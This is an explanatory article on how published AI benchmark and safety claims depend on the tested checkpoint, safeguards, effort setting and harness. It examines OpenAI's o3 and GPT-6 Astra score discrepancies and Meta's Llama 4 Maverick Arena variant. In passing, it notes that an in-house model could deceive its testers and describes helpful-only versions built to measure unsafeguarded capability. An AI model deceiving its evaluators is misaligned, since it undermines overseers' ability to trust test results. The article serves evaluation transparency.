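# Which model checkpoint should published capability claims rest on?

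## What a checkpoint is and how a tested model can differ from the one people use

Companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish claims about what those models can do. These include scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), ratings of how dangerous a model might be, and results such as new mathematical proofs. Most appear on a launch page or in a *system card*, the developer's public report on a model's tests and safeguards, which some companies call a model card or model report. One product name in these documents can cover several versions of a model. For instance, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with scores from a different version from the one it put on sale four months later.

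A language model consists mainly of its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A *checkpoint* is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training; some system cards call it a "snapshot". Ordinary users interact with a *released version*, which consists of the weights, safeguards and settings that the developer has made available to the public or to customers. Whether a published claim holds for the released version depends on which checkpoint the developer tested and how it set up the test.

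### From one training run to many checkpoints

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers improve it with post-training. For ChatGPT, OpenAI fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers save checkpoints throughout training, and two checkpoints can give different answers to the same question.

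A tested model can also differ from the released one in its *safeguards*, the measures that stop a model giving harmful help. Some are refusals trained into the weights; others are outside filters, often smaller models called classifiers, that inspect requests and answers. To find out what a model could do if all its safeguards failed, developers train a *helpful-only version* to answer requests without refusing. *Pre-mitigation* results are measured before safeguards apply, and *post-mitigation* results are measured with them in place. Despite these names, there may be no earlier checkpoint without refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may train a model for several goals at once, refusal among them. The developer then has to build a helpful-only version specially, as a separate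 branch of training, and its other abilities may differ somewhat from the released model's.

Near the end of post-training, the developer picks a *release candidate*, a checkpoint it intends to ship but may still change slightly. (The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) uses the stricter term "launch candidate" for a tested version identical to the final one.) Developers differ in how close to the end they test. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company ran every evaluation on a "near-final release checkpoint". The scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 come from the final snapshots unless a passage specifies otherwise. Those two products have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so two names can refer to one checkpoint.

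A model can keep changing after release. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT. Each involved new post-training, and the company often tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model and evaluating that model for launch. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into three layers. At the model layer, the weights change. At the system layer, the provider changes what surrounds the weights, such as filters or the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message). At the surface layer, the chatbot and the API (the interface through which programmers call a model) stop matching each other. OpenAI acknowledges one such mismatch in a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch page, where it describes the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations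 as "slightly different" from the one in the API.

Many of these changes don't show in a model's name. "GPT-5" is the name of a family, while "gpt-5-2025-08-07" identifies one fixed snapshot. Providers also offer aliases, which are stable names that they redirect to newer models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently reached. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests.

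Even a fixed snapshot can reach users in more than one form. Hosting companies often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it costs less to run. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on measuring and serving such models, therefore defines a checkpoint more strictly, as the exact object under test, and counts a quantized derivative as a different checkpoint. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of OpenAI's openly downloadable gpt-oss-120b. Of two companies that host it, Together AI states the precision at which it serves the model and Groq does not.

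### A score belongs to a checkpoint and its configuration

Everything around the weights that affects a score makes up the *configuration*. Besides safeguards and the system prompt, it includes the *effort setting*, which governs how much computation the model may spend on an answer, and the *harness*, the software and tools through which the model works on a test. For a given benchmark, then, a score is a function of at least four things:

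S(weights, safeguards, effort, harness)

Here, system prompt text counts as a safeguard if it is meant to prevent harm, and as part of the harness otherwise.

The table shows how the function behaves in an invented example where a developer tests a model on 100 computer-security tasks. The first row is the released version, and each of the next four rows changes one item.

| Weights | Safeguards | Effort | Harness | Tasks solved |
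|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | Filters on | Standard | Basic | 52 |
| Three weeks earlier | Filters on | Standard | Basic | 49 |
| Final | Filters off | Standard | Basic | 61 |
| Final | Filters on | Maximum | Basic | 58 |
| Final | Filters on | Standard | Extra tools | 60 |
| Final | Filters off | Maximum | Extra tools | 71 |

The developer could publish 71 and truthfully say it tested the final weights, even though a customer gets 52. A rival that tested a three-week-old checkpoint in the customer's configuration would be off by only three tasks, so naming the checkpoint is not enough. A reader also cannot calculate the last row from the others. Adding the separate gains of 9, 6 and 8 to 52 gives 75, which is too high because some tasks can be solved with either more effort or better tools, and those count only once. The figures represent averages over many runs because a model's answers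 vary. A single run of each version could easily miss a gap of three tasks.

Differences between real configurations can change a score by more than this. xAI measured how often Grok 4 Fast knowingly made false statements under pressure, using a set of 1,000 questions called MASK. The rate was 0.47 with reasoning switched on and 0.63 with it off. When xAI added a few sentences to the system prompt telling the model to answer truthfully, the rates fell to 0.21 and 0.54. The highest of these four rates is three times the lowest. It is hard to tell which one applied to the model people used in September 2025, because xAI contradicts itself. It says in one passage that it built the honesty instruction into Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the deployed system prompt has no such instruction.

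Developers can also misconfigure their test runs. Nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

The second slot in the notation cannot always be changed independently of the weights. A developer can switch off an outside filter without changing the weights, but it cannot switch off refusals that were trained into the model. Testing without those refusals requires a helpful-only version, which has different weights as well as different safeguards. Any difference in score then reflects both the removal of refusals and any other effects of the separate training.

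Some services use *fallback*, which automatically passes a flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model. A score for such a service can therefore reflect two sets of weights. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how fallback works for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When classifiers flag a prompt in areas such as cybersecurity or biology, the service can either refuse or pass the prompt to Claude Opus 4.8, and it tells the user about the switch. When OpenAI ran the newer Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, a related medical test, it let Claude Opus 5 answer wherever Fable's provider refused, and reported a score of 58.1%. That score is a reasonable estimate of what a customer with fallback would get, but it doesn't measure Fable's weights alone, and OpenAI did not report how much the Opus answers affected it.

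### Four kinds of claim

"Our model scores 71" can mean several things, and the right version to test depends on which of them the developer is asserting.

Most readers will take a published capability claim to describe what a user gets today. Evidence for that has to come from the released version, accessed as a customer would access it, with filters on, the ordinary system prompt, an effort setting customers can buy, and any fallback answers included in the results. The claim also needs a date, because the next update may change the result.

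Risk assessors usually want to know what a misuser could get if the safeguards failed. Developers compare the answer with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which their own policy or a rule requires extra protection. Testing the released version alone isn't enough, because a refusal looks much like an inability. Testers need a helpful-only version about as capable as the released one, and serious *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, more computation or additional training. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on AI developers' practices by their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends matching that effort to what realistic adversaries could manage. It also recommends leaving a margin, because people often find better techniques within months of a release. Testers have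 to attack the released version itself to assess separately how likely the safeguards are to fail.

High results are more informative than low ones in such an assessment. If an early checkpoint can already do something dangerous, the developer learns that this training run can produce that ability. A failure doesn't rule the ability out, because the final checkpoint may still succeed, and so may the same checkpoint when used by someone more skilled.

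A developer may also make claims about the capabilities of the models it has in house. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to make generally available and shared only with a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. These claims need tests on the strongest internal checkpoint, in the harness the company's own staff use, because scores from the public product would understate the in-house capabilities. The claims matter for safety as well as prestige because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, a model can pose risks before any public release if it acts on its own, deceives its testers, or has weights that a capable adversary might steal.

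The narrowest claim is that a particular result was once produced. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said the model had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240. A mathematician can check whether the theorem is true by reading the proof, without knowing which checkpoint helped produce it. The checkpoint matters once someone treats the proof as evidence of what the model can do. They then need a record of the weights, the harness, the number of attempts and how much of the work people did. Even with that record, one success does not establish a success rate or show that a customer could get the same result from the product on sale.

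### Why the versions drift apart in ordinary work

The tested model can differ from the released one without any intent to mislead, because testing takes time and the model keeps changing meanwhile. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish mostly automated benchmarks within days. For a model near a threshold of concern, closer tests of specific dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the candidate, and longer if something worrying turns up. If a launch is set for the 30th of the month and the tests need two weeks, the testers must have their checkpoint by the 16th. If the post-training team then keeps fixing faults until the 28th, the published results describe a model twelve days older than the product. The developer could instead stop all changes for two weeks, but a company racing its competitors will be reluctant to do so.

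In April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reported that GPT-4 had received six months of testing, while testers had only days for o3. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then continued to develop. OpenAI answered that those checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It may well have been right, but confirming this requires scores for both. The Frontier Model Forum reported in the same month that some developers were trying to compare versions with less testing, by testing a nearby snapshot in full and then using automated metrics to confirm that later changes stayed within bounds. The Forum judged these techniques not yet reliable. It advised testing a model the same as, or very similar to, the one being deployed, and being conservative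 when estimating how much abilities might change between snapshots.

Developers tend to add outside filters late because they tune them to an existing model. OpenAI based some of GPT-6 Astra's launch safeguards, including a new system for monitoring misaligned behaviour, on what it learned from running the model inside the company. Developers also have a good reason to leave filters out of many tests. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards to check whether the model's underlying behaviour meets its standard, because a filter that caught every bad answer would hide the model's bad behaviour. Filters also change after launch. At release, Astra refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a security flaw by using it, and OpenAI planned to introduce less restrictive safeguards within weeks through a programme for defenders. Customers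 in that programme would then have a different configuration from the one at launch, without any new training.

Developers often retest an older model when they compare a new one with it. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at their launch. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in its own launch documents and in the Astra card may therefore come from different checkpoints, even though both appear under the same name.

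## OpenAI's o3 and GPT-6 Astra: launch scores from versions or settings that were not on sale

The o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1, a well-known reasoning test, than the o3 it began selling in April 2025. The test comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. Each task shows a few small coloured grids before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models had struggled with these puzzles for years, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

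OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test o3 and help present the results. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks with six samples (separate attempts) per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times the compute. ARC Prize later estimated the cost of the two runs at about $2,700 and $456,000, based on the price of o3-pro, a more expensive product. Only the cheaper run met the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard.

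ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the version of o3 on sale in April scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium on the same kind of unpublished tasks. Seven of the medium-effort tasks returned no answer, and ARC Prize counted them as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, almost 16 points below the cheaper preview run.

High effort would have made the best comparison, since it was the setting on sale that came closest to the preview's heavy use of compute. But at that setting o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and failed or timed out on the rest. It got 82% of those 37 right, or about 30 tasks. Its true score could lie anywhere between 30% and 93%, depending on the other 63. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first, so the 82% overstated its ability.

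### Five changes at once

OpenAI confirmed that the two versions differed, and ARC Prize listed five differences: the model itself, added image input, available compute, training data, and tuning for chat and other products.

The change of model could account for the whole drop. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, OpenAI said the released o3 was smaller and had a different architecture. Smaller models usually reason less well, though nobody outside the company knows how much smaller this one was.

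Training data is another strong candidate. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set and told ARC Prize that it did not train the released model directly on the benchmark. Using a public training set is legitimate, and the unpublished tasks still require a model to work out rules for itself, but practice on similar puzzles can teach it the format and common kinds of rules. In December ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much of the 75.7% score depended on the training.

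Less compute probably explains part of the drop, but perhaps not all of it. Multiplying the preview's compute by 172 added only 11.8 points, while the cheaper preview run already scored 22.7 points above the released model at medium effort. Even the cheaper run used a lot of compute, though, with six samples per task and an average of about 56,000 tokens (fragments of words) per sample. Tuning for chat may also have made o3 worse at puzzles. Image input seems the least likely cause, because the released model could still take the puzzles as text.

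Outsiders cannot separate these causes, because OpenAI changed everything at once and never sold the preview. Outsiders could run the released o3 six times per task and combine the answers, which would show how much of the gap extra attempts close. Only OpenAI could run the preview at the released model's effort settings, or train a copy of the preview without the ARC puzzles.

A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of them using a lot of compute. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and measured about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more compute, and noted that OpenAI's test covered 180 problems while its own covered 290. The two percentages are even harder to compare because the questions had changed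 as well as the model.

The December results were good evidence of what OpenAI had built but a poor guide to how the product would perform, and the shared name made it easy to assume they applied to both. On the day OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize added a note to the top of its December article explaining that the released version was not the one it had tested.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores change on launch day

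OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra launch page shortly after 2 pm Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different figures. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page for Fortune magazine in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* and found that the figures for five benchmarks had changed. The last column of the table comes from a later copy of the page.

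| Test | Model | First version | Republished | Next evening | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
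| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, stayed at 97.6% throughout. Its lead over Fable 5.1 temporarily grew from about 10 points to about 20 because its rivals' scores fell.

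An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run" ("scaffold" means harness). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had made fixes so that the page would give its best estimate of how the available models perform.

Noise can explain some of the changes in the mathematics scores. The Tier 4 scores all match, to within a tenth of a point, a whole number of problems out of 41. If the test has 41 problems, each is worth about 2.4 points, so Sol's score moved by one problem and Fable 5.1's initially fell by four. A model that solves 85% of such problems could easily differ by four between two runs if its results on each problem were independent. But a model tends to solve many of the same problems each time, so the swings should be smaller. Forlini notes that companies usually take rivals'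 scores from published leaderboards, so OpenAI may instead have copied a different entry.

Noise is a poor explanation for the changes in the hallucination figures. Astra's rate fell by 2.2 points and Sol's by 2.8, and then both returned to exactly their old values, which would be unlikely with fresh runs. OpenAI more probably substituted results from a different version of the test, for instance one with a new grader or new questions, and then restored the original results.

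### A score for Sol that customers may not have been able to get

The ExploitBench change is the hardest to reconcile with a promise to describe available models. For this internal test, OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how often a model could exploit them to run its own code. The change raised Sol's score from 5.5% to 11.5%, equivalent to roughly one more flaw out of the 20. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level not commercially available for Sol, and that it was looking into going back to 5.5%.

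OpenAI did go back, but it gave a different reason for the gap. In a footnote, it calls the 5.5% an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using maximum effort would not face. It adds that Sol reached 11.5% "at similar settings" when it hit fewer limits. Both explanations could be true if the second run had a looser turn limit and also used an effort level not on sale. In that case, 5.5% would understate what a customer would get, and 11.5% might overstate it.

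Astra scored 39.0% on the same test, about seven times Sol's lower score but only 3.4 times its higher one. So the correction, which by OpenAI's first account brought Sol's score closer to the product's, also made Astra's advance over Sol look larger.

### Were the reruns selective?

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, suspected that marketing played a part. They told Forlini that a company can very quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a higher score, which critics call "benchmaxxing", and that doing so is "better for their marketing".

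The launch-day changes only weakly support this suspicion. By the next evening, OpenAI had reversed the improvement in Astra's hallucination rate and undone part of the drop in Fable 5.1's mathematics score. Raising Sol's ExploitBench score narrowed Astra's lead, and the new HealthBench Professional scores helped Anthropic. A company that kept only flattering reruns would have made different changes. Astra's lasting gain in the table was 0.2 points on a coding test, which is too small to matter to a customer, though OpenAI still published it.

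Reuel and Hardy's stronger complaint was that the GPT-6 Astra system card contains "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits even the number of items. Without that number, a reader cannot judge whether noise could explain the difference between 4.2% and 2%, as OpenAI argued. If each item counts once, the difference on a test of 200 items would be four or five answers, which could easily be chance. On a test of 5,000, it would be 110 answers, and chance would be a very poor explanation.

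Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He told Forlini that the checkpoint, configuration, harness and grading are typically still changing in the final days before a launch. But he wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI describes many test settings in the footnotes to its launch page but does not record which scores it revised or when.

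### "Maximum at any effort"

Below its results, OpenAI states, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Where it had results at several effort settings, it published the highest. OpenAI also warns that it ran the tests in its research environment or through the API, and that ordinary ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its system prompt and tools differ. The table does not show which effort setting produced each score, so a customer who wants the advertised performance can't tell which setting to pay for, or whether that setting is on sale.

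Taking the highest score across effort settings also pushes scores up slightly even when effort makes no real difference, because the best of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark from ARC Prize, seems to be an example. OpenAI's draft for journalists had 98.6%, and the published page had 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 98.6% at "max" effort and 99.9% at "high", two settings lower, so OpenAI probably replaced the first with the second. Astra is unlikely to play better at lower effort, so the extra 1.3 points may well be luck.

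Effort had a tiny effect there because of the harness ARC Prize used for those runs. With another harness, effort mattered a great deal.

### One model scoring 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses an action, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. The model therefore benefits from remembering what it has already tried.

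In July 2026 OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them (*compaction*), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

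OpenAI argued that its settings were closer to real use because they matched those of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

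| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by as much as 45 points on the Standard harness, but by about three with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. A likely reason is that a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again at every move. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper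 at every setting.

Unlike o3's December scores, the 99.9% result relied on features that customers could also use. TNW acknowledges that any developer can call them through OpenAI's API, yet it concludes that an assembled system earned the score while OpenAI sells only a model. That seems too harsh, because OpenAI sells the memory features along with the model and uses them in its own products. The Provider Adapter is probably the better guide to what Astra can do in Codex, though Codex also offers tools that ARC Prize did not allow. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under the same minimal conditions.

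OpenAI's launch table compared scores from different harnesses. It placed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both of which came from the Standard harness. Opus 5 was also at a disadvantage because it had been tested only at high effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes this to a short testing window. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote, but not that the other two models had run without it. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% without mentioning the difference in harness.

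On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, and the part of the gain that a reader can most safely credit to the new model. The other 37 points came with the change of harness, which would have raised Sol's score too, as its result on the public games had already shown.

A more elaborate harness can raise an old model's score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Sol write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Sol reached 95.35% on the public games with the same weights that had scored 13.33% in ARC Prize's test. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result, so the figure is somewhat inflated. Even so, a harness can produce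 a gain as large as one between two generations of model.

### The November results and ARC Prize's policy

Two months after Astra's launch, scores with the Provider Adapter had little room left to rise. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

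On the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 is ahead. It scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's AI newsletter post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). In another November post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's model therefore trails by nearly nine points on this harness, though it leads by about two in the other list. OpenAI's progress since September is also easier to see in its Standard harness scores, which rose from 62.7% to 70.3%, than in the other pair of scores, 99.9% and 100%.

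ARC Prize promised in September to publish both kinds of result from then on. Under its current testing policy, it must report them separately and label the harness used for each. The *Results* table does neither, because it has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and no harness labels. A reader would compare GPT-6.2's 100.00% with GPT-5.6's 7.78% and repeat the mistake from Astra's launch.

The policy handles reasoning effort better. ARC Prize often tests a model at several reasoning levels and must disclose and explain any it leaves out. For each model, it writes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. Tools such as code execution stay off unless the file specifies otherwise. However, each score comes from a single run, so a difference as small as the one between Astra's 98.6% and 99.9% deserves little weight.

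ARC Prize's policy also caps the cost of each run on unpublished tasks at $10,000. Every Astra run in the table above cost more, and the policy contains no exception for them. ARC Prize also requires providers not to retain its test questions, and it at first declined to test Claude Fable 5 for this reason, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

None of these rules would prevent another case like o3's. ARC Prize can still test a model before release and must then publish the result within 30 days after the model's release, but it has no general duty to retest the version that customers receive. ARC Prize calls results marked "preview" unofficial in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, and promises there to retest one model after release. It voluntarily retested o3 and published the result within a week of the April release.

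## Llama 4 Maverick: a leaderboard rank earned by an unreleased variant

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone could download, and advertised a rating of 1417 on the leaderboard LMArena, which put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A different version of Maverick had earned that rating. The downloadable version ranked 32nd a week later.

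LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now calls itself Arena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports teams. It gives each model a rating R, so that the chance of model A beating model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

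Two models with equal ratings each win half the time against each other. A lead of 10 points gives a 51.4% chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. Arena fits the ratings to all the votes at once, so it can compare two models through shared opponents even if they have never been paired directly. A rating such as 1417 is meaningful only in how far it is above or below other models' ratings.

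### What Meta disclosed

Meta disclosed that the versions differed, though not prominently. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credits the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" in the same sentence that reports it, but doesn't explain how that version differed from the one offered for download that day. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), small print in Meta's materials described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality". Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the second-place ranking had been impressive until the small print came to light. He called the score worthless because "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

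Within days, Arena said in a statement that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, added the downloadable version to the site, and promised to update its rules. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the existing rules.

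The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons in the published battles. Users soon noticed that the downloadable version lacked this expressive style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

Arena can estimate how much style helps a model by adding measures of style to its rating formula. This *style control* gives a model less credit for votes that the length and formatting of its answers would predict. With style control, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. In a later analysis, Arena also controlled for emojis and emotional tone, and Maverick was again among the models that lost rank. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. These results are observational, and cheerful answers may also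 have been better in other ways, so they can't show that cheerfulness itself won the votes.

The fall to 32nd place probably exaggerates the difference in ability. The Decoder cautions that many models' scores were very close together, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used Anthropic model. On a set of seven standard tests run by Artificial Analysis, the downloadable Maverick scored 49 points, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point behind GPT-4o. The model Meta released was therefore fairly capable, though it was not the one people had liked so much in the Arena.

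### Meta's denial and LeCun's later admission

Meta denied a more serious accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, called this "simply not true" and said users saw uneven quality because hosting services were still setting up the model. Setup problems may explain some complaints, but they don't explain why Meta had a separate chat version on the leaderboard. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and confirmed that this one was "chat optimized".

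In January 2026, the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. The Decoder's article *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him from that interview as saying that "results were fudged a little bit", and adds in its own words that the team used different models for different benchmarks. That could refer only to the known substitution on Arena, or to others that nobody has documented. LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but by his own account he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His remark is therefore better evidence of how Meta's leadership saw the episode than of which scores came from which version.

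### Choosing the best of many private variants

Meta also had many versions to choose from. To find private tests, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) collected about 5,800 Arena battles between January and March 2025 and looked for anonymous models that could be traced to a company. It found 27 from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on Arena's separate vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The study had no access to the private scores, so its count doesn't show how much Meta gained by choosing among its variants.

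Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had submitted its own models to Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear in fewer battles than competitors' models.

As with taking the highest score across effort settings, publishing only the best of many variants' scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 variants that all have a true rating of 1,300, and Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points. That is roughly the error after 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, ignoring ties. Some variants will be lucky with their voters and others unlucky. On average, the best measured score will be:

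best score = true rating + c(N) × standard error

Here c(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of the 27 will therefore score about 1,320 on average, 20 points above its true level. Testing 50 variants instead of 27 would add only 2.5 points, while collecting four times as many votes per variant would halve the inflation.

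If the company releases the winner and Arena rates it again from new votes alone, its expected score falls back to 1,300, because its luck with the first voters doesn't carry over. If Arena instead adds the new votes to the first 1,200, the inflation fades more slowly, and about 7.5 of the 20 points would remain after 2,000 new votes.

In practice, some variants really are better. Suppose the true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 1,300. The winner's first score then averages 1,328, and half of the 28-point gain is real.

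| Expected score | 27 equally good variants | 27 variants of varying quality |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, first test | 1,320 | 1,328 |
| Winner, new votes only | 1,300 | 1,314 |
| Average variant, new votes only | 1,300 | 1,300 |

When a company tests several variants on Arena and releases the highest-scoring one, its users get whatever part of the score gain reflects a better model rather than chance. If it releases an average variant but advertises the top score, users get none of that improvement. More votes for the top variant would not correct the misleading score, so Arena has to test the released version, as it eventually did with Maverick.

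### How large is the effect?

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company can still benefit from that noise if it can keep the higher score and discard the lower one.

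Two different release candidates for the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Judging by the published intervals, that 38-point difference has a standard error of about 17 points, so at least part of it is probably real.

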